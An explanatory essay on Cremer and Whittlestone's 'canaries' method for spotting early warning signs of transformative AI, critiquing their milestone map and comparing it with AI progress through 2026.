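# Artificial Canaries: Cremer and Whittlestone's Method for Finding Early Warning Signs of Transformative AI

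## What the paper proposed and how the method works

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for finding early warning signs in artificial intelligence (AI) research, meaning developments people can observe now that suggest something larger may follow. They call these signs canaries, after the birds that once warned coal miners of bad air, a term they took from an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In their method, experts name the abilities that AI still lacks, draw a diagram of how those abilities depend on one another, and pick out the ones that many others depend on. When researchers achieve one of these, governments and the public have a reason to look more closely at what may come next, and ideally some time to act.

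Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and, like Jess Whittlestone, at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their first version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), won the best-paper award at a workshop on evaluating progress in AI, held alongside that year's European Conference on AI. A longer journal article followed in February 2021, adding a second rule for selecting canaries, an illustration about voter manipulation and a much fuller case for involving the public. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), *Artificial Canaries*, is a reprint in chapter 17 of *An Anthology of Global Risk* and leaves the method unchanged. Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype.

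### The problem with dates and indicators

Researchers had already spent a decade asking AI experts when advanced AI would arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported median estimates of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040–2050 and a nine-in-ten chance by 2075. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth of those contacted, replied. Their combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI within 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. Respondents who were asked a logically similar question about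 the automation of all occupations gave a combined answer of 122 years.

The definition of HLMI varies across this work. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cremer and Whittlestone define HLMI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that performs like an average human adult on the key cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks.

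Cremer and Whittlestone doubted that the surveys were reliable, because the questions were often ambiguous, expertise was defined narrowly, and respondents had no training in quantitative forecasting. Their larger complaint was that policymakers can't use even an accurate date for HLMI to work out what to watch for next year. Nor can policymakers learn from the surveys why one group estimated 30 years and the other 74, or what would change either group's mind.

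This is slightly too strong for Grace and colleagues' questionnaire, which included two questions on why people disagree about timelines and AI safety. Respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, but they dated each one separately, and no question covered whether reaching one would make another easier.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median forecast for HLMI fell from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in one a year later. They still find that question wording has a large effect on forecasts. They advise decision-makers to fix concrete triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. Such a trigger serves the same purpose as a canary, and Cremer and Whittlestone add a procedure for choosing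 one.

Some surveys now cover more than dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors will enable or block artificial general intelligence by 2040, and analysed the reasons panellists gave. This partly addresses the 2021 complaint. The survey's headline result is still a date, though. The median expert forecast is 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century.

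Cremer and Whittlestone saw the opposite weakness in projects that track AI progress, such as Stanford's AI Index and the annual State of AI Report. These projects covered many indicators of near-term progress but did not systematically try to identify which ones mattered most for preparing for transformative uses of AI. Regulators have limited time and attention for monitoring, so a long unranked list is of little help to them.

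In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described a problem of timing that others now call the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement of it: while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, and once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Canaries are meant to ease the first half of the dilemma by supplying information earlier, but a warning is much less useful if nobody can still change course. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge's own remedies went further, since he wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they would not come to rely on any single one.

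Cremer and Whittlestone wanted their warnings to support anticipatory governance, the practice of preparing for and shaping a technology's effects before they arrive. They also wanted the warnings to focus participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public help judge a technology, for example in a citizens' jury.

### Choosing an event and listing milestones

The organisers of a canary exercise must first choose the event they want to be warned about. Cremer and Whittlestone use the term transformative AI for any advance that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. They take the term from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which treats practically irreversible change as the core of the idea and distinguishes three levels of it. AI might change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare;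 it might change most of life, as electricity did; or it might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution. Human-level AI is only one of many events the method could address, and a good warning sign for it may be useless to somebody worried about jobs in one industry. The method doesn't help organisers choose the event, which Cremer and Whittlestone list among its limitations.

The first step is to collect milestones, the capabilities that experts think AI must gain on the way to the event. The organisers do this by expert elicitation, which means gathering expert judgements in a structured way through interviews, surveys or workshops. Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to HLMI, since that lies outside their expertise. But these researchers know where the methods they use every day fall short, and psychologists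 know which human capacities they find missing in machines. The organisers can then restate each limitation as a milestone. If an expert complains that current systems need too much data, the milestone is the ability to learn efficiently from little data. The 25 interviews behind the paper's map of HLMI followed this approach.

For HLMI, Cremer and Whittlestone would invite cognitive scientists, philosophers, developmental psychologists, evolutionary biologists and specialists in animal cognition, as well as computer scientists. Some of these experts know the order in which mental faculties develop in children or animals, which is relevant to the order of the milestones. For voter manipulation, their other example, the organisers would start with people who run online political campaigns and fake accounts, because they know what still limits them. If these people said that voters leave a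 conversation once they notice they are talking to a bot, the organisers would ask language-technology experts for the milestones towards a more convincing bot. Interviews can be tailored in this way, but they take time and keep the sample small. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest following them with a survey of a much larger group to see which milestones are widely accepted.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, provide an example of the kind of expert opinion the method starts from. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seventeen described roughly the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that conducts research by itself. Four proposed tracking the length of task that an AI system can finish alone. The study was not a canary exercise, but the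 path that most participants described includes a dependency (coding ability before research ability), and task length is something to measure. Nearly all the participants worked in AI, so the sample lacks the breadth that Cremer and Whittlestone ask for.

### Drawing the graph

In the second step, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts may agree on a stricter meaning, such as that progress on A is necessary for progress on B, and their choice greatly affects the third step.

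The experts can each draw a graph alone and then produce a shared one in a moderated discussion, or the whole group can build a single graph from the start. If discussion does not settle a disagreement, they vote. Cremer and Whittlestone think a large, varied group should eventually produce a more robust map, but it will find agreement harder, and organisers may be tempted to settle for a smaller, more uniform group.

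The method requires people to judge how inventions that do not yet exist depend on one another. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that this is difficult, and say that drawing one graph may take as much work as a full research project. They argue that scientists make such judgements anyway, since a researcher who picks one project over another relies on private assumptions about which advances lead to which. The graph makes those assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them. This is a good argument for drawing the graph, but it gives less reason to believe the result, because a group can share a mistaken assumption.

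### Picking the canaries

The third step is to identify the canaries on the graph, for which the 2021 article gives two rules. A milestone qualifies if it has many outgoing arrows, because progress on it unlocks many other things that the event requires. It also qualifies if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every route to some later, important milestone passes through it. The experts and organisers must decide how many arrows count as many. Cremer and Whittlestone lean towards a low threshold because they consider monitoring a few false canaries better than missing a real one.

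In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone had only the rule about outgoing arrows. They also suggested using a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram in which each milestone takes a value between 0 and 1 for the extent to which it is present, and a change in one value affects everything that depends on it. The arrows can carry weights for stronger and weaker influence, so a computer can simulate the map. Cremer and Whittlestone left the weights unspecified in their own map. By 2021 they no longer recommended any single type of graph, and they cautioned that numbers might convey false certainty on very broad questions.

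### An invented example

The graph below is invented, and its letters don't stand for real capabilities. E is the event. The experts have drawn eight arrows: A→B, A→C, A→D, G→D, B→F, C→F, D→F and F→E. Suppose for now that an arrow such as A→B means that reaching A opens a route to B, and that one open route is enough to reach a milestone.

| Milestone | Leads to | Outgoing arrows | A route to E that avoids it |
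|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | G→D→F→E |
| G | D | 1 | A→B→F→E |
| B | F | 1 | A→C→F→E |
| C | F | 1 | A→B→F→E |
| D | F | 1 | A→B→F→E |
| F | E | 1 | none |

The two rules give different answers. The 2020 rule selects only A, because A has three outgoing arrows and every other milestone has one. Yet the event could happen without A, through G and D. F is the only milestone that every route to E requires, and the 2020 rule does not select it.

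The two canaries also differ in lead time, the time between a warning sign and the event it warns of. A is three arrows from E and would give an earlier warning than F, which is immediately before E. The arrows have no durations, so the graph does not show how long before E either warning would come. Three arrows might represent ten years or ten months. Cremer and Whittlestone therefore suggest that future studies add timescales to the graph.

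Now suppose the experts use an arrow to mean that one milestone is necessary for another. B and C then require A, D requires both A and G, F requires B, C and D, and E requires F. All six milestones are now necessary for E, so the bottleneck rule no longer separates any of them from the rest. If an arrow means only that one milestone helps with another, the rule may identify no bottlenecks, because B might arrive without A and even F might be dispensable. The article lets the experts choose what an arrow means, so they need to decide this before they look for bottlenecks.

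Small revisions to the graph can also change which abilities count as canaries. If new research persuaded the experts to add two arrows to the first reading, G→B and G→C, G would have three outgoing arrows, as many as A, and would become a canary, although nothing about G itself had changed. If they added G→E instead, E could be reached without going through F, and the graph would have no bottleneck for E. They might also conclude that A is three separate abilities, one leading to B, one to C and one to D. Each would have only one outgoing arrow, so the graph would lose its most prominent canary.

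Weighting the arrows can reverse the ranking. If each of A's three arrows has a weight of 0.2 and the arrow from G to D has a weight of 0.9, A still has more arrows, but its summed influence is 0.6 and G's is 0.9.

Cremer and Whittlestone expect some of this. They note that poorly understood milestones probably consist of several smaller ones, and that newly discovered connections can turn a milestone into a canary. They suggest marking uncertain parts of the graph and taking them into account when choosing canaries. In practice, the organisers could redraw the doubtful arrows in several plausible ways and see which canaries remain, because a list based on a single drawing may reflect how the graph was drawn more than the technology itself.

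### The premise of sequence

The method is based on Cremer and Whittlestone's claim that capabilities arrive in sequence, in both engineering and cognitive development, so a few underlying ones often unlock progress in many other areas. Their example from human evolution is musical protolanguage, a song-like forerunner of speech that some researchers think made grammar possible. Their examples from AI are neural networks with many layers and stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting it in many small steps to reduce its errors. These techniques arguably laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

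The examples make the claim plausible but give it only limited support. Scholars identified both cases in hindsight, whereas a canary is useful only to people who recognise it beforehand. The AI example also concerns training techniques, while most of the milestones that experts name are abilities, such as reasoning about causes. The example is fair because the article allows new algorithms to count as canaries, but it offers little evidence that abilities come in a fixed order.

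The method depends on several assumptions about the milestones leading to the event. They must be distinct enough for observers to tell that AI has reached one but not yet another. If a single advance brings a dozen of them at once, the arrows between them give no warning. The order must also hold for machines. Although human children may need one ability before they can acquire another, engineers could find a way to the second that skips the first. Finally, some milestones must unlock more of the others than most do, because if they all unlock about the same number, there are no canaries to find.

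Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the idea of a warning sign assumes some delay between milestones, during which governments and the public can act. They also acknowledge that in some cases a canary could lead to very rapid progress on whatever follows. The useful part of the delay starts only when someone outside the laboratory notices the advance, which may be well after researchers achieve it.

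## The interviews and the map of milestones towards human-level AI

To illustrate their method, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map of the milestones on the way to HLMI and picked three canaries from it. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts that Cremer conducted in 2019 and early 2020 for a separate study of why experts disagree about deep learning, which she published in 2021. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has produced most recent progress in AI. The experts told Cremer what they thought it lacked, but they did not draw the map or choose the canaries, so the illustration tests only the first of the method's three steps with experts.

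### The 25 interviews

Cremer chose interviewees for the variety of their arguments and did not try to measure how common each view was. Of the 25, eight were machine-learning researchers and seven were computer scientists specialising in AI. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Seven interviewees were professors, nine were postdoctoral or senior academic researchers, six did research in companies or institutes, and three were doctoral students. Cremer and Whittlestone gave a slightly different breakdown in 2020, with nine people in machine learning, five in computer science and one in animal cognition, perhaps because some interviewees had worked in more than one field.

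The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer gave everyone the same definition of HLMI and asked what limited deep learning as a way of reaching it. She asked open questions, such as what deep learning will never be able to do and why nobody can yet automate the writing of a scientific paper's discussion section. She adapted them to each person's field, so a philosopher did not have to answer questions about technical attacks on neural networks. Because no tests for HLMI existed, the interviewees could decide which human abilities mattered. Their answers ranged from narrow technical faults to the lack of conscious experience.

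Cremer reports several biases in the sample. Of the 25 researchers, 23 were white men. Several women declined an interview, but no men did. She preferred people who were nearby or familiar with HLMI, and most interviewees worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. This sample may miss researchers who consider HLMI a confused idea, and who might have named other obstacles or rejected the exercise. Cremer conducted every interview and sorted the answers into themes alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

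### Where optimists and pessimists split

Cremer looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support opposite conclusions. She found five, and describes the list as incomplete:

- **Abstraction:** whether neural networks form abstract representations effectively.
- **Generalisation:** whether the ability of networks to handle examples outside their training data is a good reason for optimism.
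- **Explanatory models:** whether deep learning can build compact models of cause and effect, and whether intelligence needs them.
- **Planning:** whether long-term planning will emerge once networks train in sufficiently complex environments.
- **Intervention:** whether AI has to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning can support this.

Optimists gave HLMI a higher probability of arriving soon. They thought researchers might already have all the basic insights they needed. More data and computing power could then bring much of the remaining progress, and new skills such as reasoning and planning might appear as networks grew. Pessimists agreed that deep learning was useful but thought that essential ideas were missing, and they often argued from what they knew of animal intelligence. They doubted that scale would solve the problem, because they thought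 networks needed disproportionately more data for each new feature they learned.

Pessimists took the weak grammar of existing systems as a sign of a missing insight. Optimists expected deep learning to overcome such weaknesses, or thought that some of the missing abilities were not essential to intelligence. Interviewees differed mostly in how likely they considered each possibility, and few took a definite stance.

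### From limitations to milestones

Cremer and Whittlestone restated the limitations as milestones. For example, the complaint that networks cannot handle mathematics became the milestone of mathematical reasoning, which they define as the ability to develop, identify and search for proofs and to follow logical deductions. Other milestones include common sense, reading comprehension and causal reasoning.

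Their table has 34 milestones, whereas Cremer's interview study lists 40 limitations, and neither version of the canaries paper explains the difference. Cremer and Whittlestone may have merged some limitations when they restated them, but at least one seems to be missing. Cremer reports that interviewees named adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network fail, and the table has no matching milestone. Six more entries, each with its own arrows, could have changed the choice of canaries.

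The table keeps each interviewee's own terms, so some entries overlap. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that cross-domain generalisation (applying what a system learned in one task to another) looks much like analogical reasoning, and they leave it to future research to determine which milestones are separate. Interpretability is an odd milestone because, as they define it, it is an ability of the people who study a network. Conscious perception is odd because it has no agreed test, so observers could not tell when AI had reached it. The table also doesn't show how many experts named each limitation.

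Turning every limitation into a milestone leans towards the pessimists' view. The map includes abilities that some optimists considered inessential, and it separates many milestones that optimists expected to reach together by increasing scale. An optimist might have put computing power at the root of the map, with arrows to most of the other milestones, making it the obvious canary. In the table, scale appears only as something deep learning does badly. The scalability milestone is the ability to learn new features without disproportionately more data, model parameters and computing power, which restates the pessimists' complaint as a goal. But engineers can reach a milestone by any route, so an optimist could accept many of the entries and object mainly to the arrows.

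### The map and its three canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves, using the program VenSim, and they describe the map as "far from definitive". In one part, the ability to form abstract concepts leads to the ability to account for things that cannot be observed, which leads to causal reasoning. They coloured the milestones with the most outgoing arrows and named three of them as candidate canaries.

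One candidate is the ability to form representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement. A representation is the form in which a network holds what it has taken in. Variable binding means attaching a symbol to a representation so that the system can reuse it, much as x in algebra can stand for any number. A system with this ability can understand "Anna gave Ben a book" as a giver, a receiver and a gift, and can put other people in those roles without relearning what giving is. Disentanglement means separating an observation into its components. If a system holds the colour of a red cup separately from its shape, it can recognise a blue cup after seeing blue only on other objects. Cremer and Whittlestone hypothesise that this ability underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

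The table lists representation, variable binding and disentanglement as three milestones, but the map combines them in a single box. That box has the outgoing arrows of all three, so it is more likely to qualify as a canary.

Flexible memory, the second candidate, is the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. The third is positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible features of a scene, such as number or intention. For example, someone watching a man reach towards a high shelf sees only the movement and has to infer that he wants something from it. Positing unobservables was not one of the two canaries Cremer and Whittlestone named in 2020, and they give no reason for adding it in 2021. Causal reasoning is the only milestone their text describes as depending on it, and any others would appear only in the diagram.

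### Flexible memory, arrow by arrow

Cremer and Whittlestone give detailed reasons for the arrows around only one canary, flexible memory, which has one incoming arrow and five outgoing ones.

| Arrow | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Representation → flexible memory | A system can store detailed input only in a compressed and therefore abstract form. |
| Flexible memory → reinterpretation | To reinterpret old data in light of new information, a system has to retrieve and alter what it has stored. |
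| Flexible memory → learning from dynamic data | As the data changes, a system has to store, retrieve and modify what it learned earlier. |
| Flexible memory → continual learning | The same reason applies to learning continuously over time. |
| Flexible memory → navigating brittle environments | Where rewards come long after actions, a system has to remember both and keep updating its best guess about what works. |
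| Flexible memory → analogical reasoning | To compare abstract representations, a system has to retrieve those it formed from earlier observations. |

Each reason is plausible, but the five arrows from flexible memory may not lead to five separate abilities. Learning from dynamic data means learning from a continually changing stream of data, and continual learning means learning continuously as new data arrives. The two definitions are nearly the same, and a single reason covers both arrows. If the experts had merged these milestones, flexible memory would have had four outgoing arrows.

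Cremer and Whittlestone also weaken the arrow to reinterpretation by defining flexible memory in two ways. Their table defines it as the ability to store, recognise and retrieve knowledge for use in new environments and tasks. Their explanation of the arrows adds the ability to update that knowledge when the system learns something new. Under the second definition, a system with flexible memory can already do much of what reinterpretation requires, so the arrow is partly true by definition and less informative about the order of future inventions.

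Most of the reasons in the table are that a system needs flexible memory before it can do something else. At best, this shows that the later ability will not arrive before flexible memory. It does not show that the ability will arrive soon afterwards, which is what a government would want to know from a warning. Cars need wheels, but people had wheels for thousands of years before anyone built a car. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone defined an arrow as meaning that progress on one milestone makes progress on the next more likely. To support that claim, they would need to show that poor memory is the main obstacle to the later abilities.

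Researchers could test this with one of the follow-up studies that Cremer and her co-author suggested in 2020, which would measure the effect of better memory structures on performance in brittle environments. If agents with better memory did much better at tasks with long-delayed rewards, the arrow would have some experimental support. If their performance hardly changed, flexible memory could still be necessary, but something else would be holding progress back.

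### How far the evidence goes

The interviews are good evidence of the range of arguments among experts in 2019 and early 2020, and the map gives future organisers a concrete example of what the method could produce. Neither is evidence that experts agree on the arrows or the canaries, because nobody asked the 25 interviewees about them. Cremer and Whittlestone cite an earlier survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible, and call their own map one of many possible maps.

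Later survey evidence also counts against the map, but only weakly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, tested whether respondents who expected human-level AI early also expected other AI milestones early. It found no significant relationship in two statistical models (p = 0.695 and p = 0.785). If researchers saw those milestones as steps towards human-level AI, one might expect the two sets of forecasts to be correlated. The evidence is weak because the survey's milestones were not the 34 in the canaries paper, and because random variation in people's forecasts could hide a real relationship.

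In her earlier interview study, Cremer said she was not trying to predict what deep learning would be able to do or when HLMI would arrive. She also warned against using the data to estimate AI progress more than a few years ahead, because it concerned deep learning as it then was, and researchers might change the methods or make progress without deep learning. She could not say how many of the 40 limitations were real or fundamental, and the interviewees did not agree on what deep learning was.

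Given this warning, restating the limitations as milestones towards HLMI stretches the data too far, since many experts thought HLMI was decades away. Cremer and Whittlestone present the canaries as tentative, but a reader who sees only the finished map could easily mistake complaints about the technology of 2019 for requirements for human-level AI. Comparing the complaints with what AI has done since can show which ones lasted.

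### The risk of speeding up AI progress

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that mapping milestones to warn people about AI could also help researchers build it, by highlighting important research projects and improving the field's research plans. They say organisers should use the method with caution, and that this risk has to be weighed against the benefit of being able to discuss and shape AI's effects in advance. They expect the benefits to be much larger than the harms, particularly when the method brings expert knowledge to people who have little say in debates about AI. In the 2020 version of the paper, they also wanted organisers to consider the risks of progress on each canary and discuss them with AI developers.

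The worry applies especially to canaries, because a milestone that unlocks many others is useful to monitor and, for the same reason, attractive to work on. AI companies can also act on a map faster than governments can. Cremer had already used the interview data to guide research. In the interview study, she wrote that expert disagreement provides a road map for progress towards AI, and she proposed an agenda of experiments and benchmarks to overcome the limitations of deep learning. She presented progress in AI as a goal that optimists and pessimists shared. Within about a year, the same 25 interviews were also being used to warn of where that research might lead.

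Publishing the map probably did little to help developers. Researchers were already working on many of the limitations, as the interviewees knew, and an engineer could not learn from such a general map how to build flexible memory. A detailed map with technical milestones would be more useful to both regulators and developers. Respondents to an exercise reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, asked which forecasting information could be hazardous and how to decide what to share. Cremer and Whittlestone offer no procedure for making that decision. Organisers could, for example, tell a regulator which canaries to monitor and leave the full graph unpublished, although this would make public debate harder.

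### The risk of a wrong map

Cremer and Whittlestone also consider whether a wrong map could be worse than none, because it could direct attention to the wrong area of AI, waste money and distract people from more important problems. They reply that the realistic alternatives are no preparation or preparation guided by the scattered guesses of individual scholars, which they expect to be wrong more often than the structured judgement of a group.

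This is a reasonable defence of the full method, but it does not cover the HLMI map. Cremer and Whittlestone drew that map themselves, so it is much closer to the individual guesses the method is supposed to improve on. The reply also does not address false reassurance. If regulators watch flexible memory and nothing happens, they may relax while AI advances by a route the map leaves out. Choosing more canaries from the map, as Cremer and Whittlestone recommend, does not help if the important ability is missing from it.

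Cremer and Whittlestone say that the only way to find out how accurate the method is would be to try it and compare its predictions with later research. This would be difficult for the HLMI map, because it has no dates and no tests for when AI has reached a milestone, so two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it has flexible memory.

### No full trial so far

In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that their preliminary results would "form the basis for a full study with a broader range of experts". They do not appear to have published one. In the 2024 reprint, they still say that they do not show a full implementation and that future work must test the method in practice. Cremer's list of publications, as of December 2025, includes no such study. No full trial in which experts draw the HLMI graph seems to be public, whether by Cremer and Whittlestone or by other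 researchers.

The closest later work is a study of AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 2022 to October 2023. In this study, experts did produce the diagrams. The institute calls them conditional trees and describes them as simplified Bayesian networks, graphs that show how the probability of one event depends on whether others happen. The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Its final event was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which is much more extreme than HLMI.

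Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting website, lets anyone forecast that outcome and the four nearer-term indicators that the study found most informative. Other questions in the set pair each indicator with the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a probability of 3% if an indicator event happens and 1% if it does not. Unlike a count of arrows, the difference shows how much the forecaster would learn from the event. Organisers of a canary exercise could ask their experts for the same two estimates for each milestone. The experts would still need to debate the arrows, because the estimates would not show whether one ability enables another.

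## How the predicted warning signs compare with what AI has done since

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted later research to confirm or refute the map, and nearly six years of AI progress now allow a rough version of that check. The map has no dates, so a milestone can't be called early or late, but it is possible to check which milestones AI has reached and whether they came in the order the arrows imply. The order matters more, because a canary is useless if it appears after the event it was meant to warn of. The eight milestones below are a selection from the 34, and researchers designed most of the tests for other purposes.

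### Language, images, mathematics and theories

AI has reached the grammar milestone, which is the ability to build sentences correctly and analyze their structure. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025) tested the analysis by asking language models to draw the trees that linguists use to show sentence structure. OpenAI's o1 did this far better than the other models they tried.

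Reading comprehension, as the paper defines it, includes following themes and relations between characters in long texts. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2025), a benchmark based on novels, found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding beyond about 64,000 tokens, or roughly 50,000 words. Those models are more than a year old. For visual question answering, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 scored 84.2%, within the range of human experts, on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. However, most MMMU questions are multiple-choice, while the milestone requires answering open-ended questions.

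Progress in mathematics is easier to document. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. At its release in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder Tier 4, for which professors and postdoctoral researchers turned weeks of their own research into questions with checkable answers. The best score was then about 5%, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set of 43 problems, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts,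 whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. AI has clearly reached the milestone, which does not require solving open problems. Much of mathematics is still hard for AI, though, and Astra had solved only 2 of the 68 open problems in another Epoch test.

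Theorising is harder to judge because the milestone combines proposing testable hypotheses with understanding how data should change them. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) provides good evidence that AI can propose testable hypotheses. It describes a Google system that suggested existing drugs for treating a form of leukaemia, some of which inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. There is weaker evidence that AI understands how data should change a hypothesis. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) found that leading models often kept relying on early, mistaken assumptions about an unfamiliar environment even when feedback contradicted them.

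### Memory and learning from experience

A language model can retain something in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or it can work from a record kept outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, expresses the difference in a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and e for new experience. The term s covers whatever the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures. U is the rule by which e changes θ and s. If the weights are frozen, only s changes, and the model has to read its notes, or a long record of earlier work, each time it needs them.

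The interviewees in 2019 were discussing the limits of neural networks, so most of them were probably thinking of memory stored in the weights. But the definition of flexible memory does not specify where a system keeps its knowledge, and most of the recent progress has come from memory outside the weights.

Asawa and colleagues measured how much such memory helps. In one of their tasks, an AI system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, and should need fewer queries as it learns what the names mean. The researchers also run the same system without memory of earlier questions. The gain is the improvement with memory as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the maximum score is 1, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6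 with its full history in view, had an average gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%, and a dedicated memory system called ACE achieved 8.6%.

*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 in the Claude Code program, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks. These scores are a less direct measure of learning, because an agent that lacks the skill for the first level also fails the other four.

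Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game, and that they improved almost as much as human players. Ten games is very little data, so the result is also some evidence of efficient learning. But a model's original training still uses far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, which was a large part of the interviewees' complaint.

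Progress has been slower on models that learn by updating their weights. Further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses abilities it already had. *Deep Fusion Memory* (2026) avoids this by freezing the main model and training a separate memory module. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes two designs that let a model update some of its weights during use, but they improved retrieval only after training on tens of billions of tokens. In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a model that can adjust its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) says he thinks this work could be a major turning point. In the test he describes, the model repaired a deliberately damaged version of itself, which is much easier to check than whether a model can learn for months without forgetting.

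| Milestone | Reached by late 2026? | Source | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Yes | Beguš and colleagues | 2025 |
| Reading comprehension | Mostly; whole novels were still difficult in 2025 | *Too Long, Didn't Model* | 2025 |
| Visual question answering | Mostly | OpenAI's GPT-5 results | 2025 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Yes | Williams | 2026 |
| Theorising and hypothesising | Partly | Gottweis and colleagues | 2025 |
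| Flexible memory | Partly, outside the weights | Asawa and colleagues | 2026 |
| Continual learning | Partly, outside the weights | *Continual Learning Exam* | 2026 |
| Efficient learning | Partly, during use but not in training | Ou | 2026 |

### Did the milestones arrive in order?

On the map, variable binding and disentanglement come before grammar and mathematics, and flexible memory comes before work in environments with delayed rewards. AI has mastered grammar and mathematics and can do a good deal of work with delayed rewards, but its flexible memory is still incomplete, and no one announced that it had achieved variable binding.

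One explanation is that the arrows were wrong. Engineers trained larger language models on more text, without adding a special component for variable binding, and fluent grammar appeared, followed some years later by strong mathematics. Strict disentanglement may not have been necessary either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. As for memory, the agents in *Continual Learning Exam* have frozen weights and still complete many long assignments that an evaluator grades only on submission. The optimistic interviewees had expected something like this.

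The other explanation is that the prerequisites formed inside the networks without anyone noticing. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that linked people to places. They could make a model swap its answers by changing the internal activity that marked which person belonged with which place. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the two families they tested.

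*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) describes how a small network learned binding during training. The researchers trained it on programs in which a variable could equal a number or another variable, so finding an answer could take up to four steps. They also added irrelevant chains as distractions. At first the network guessed numbers at random. Then it relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program. Finally it learned a general method of following the chain, although it had no built-in mechanism for this.

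Binding is more complicated in larger models. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine language models on ten tasks and found three ways they retrieve a linked item. One depends on the item's position in the text and becomes unreliable when there are many items. A model combining all three mechanisms matched the networks' predictions with 95% agreement.

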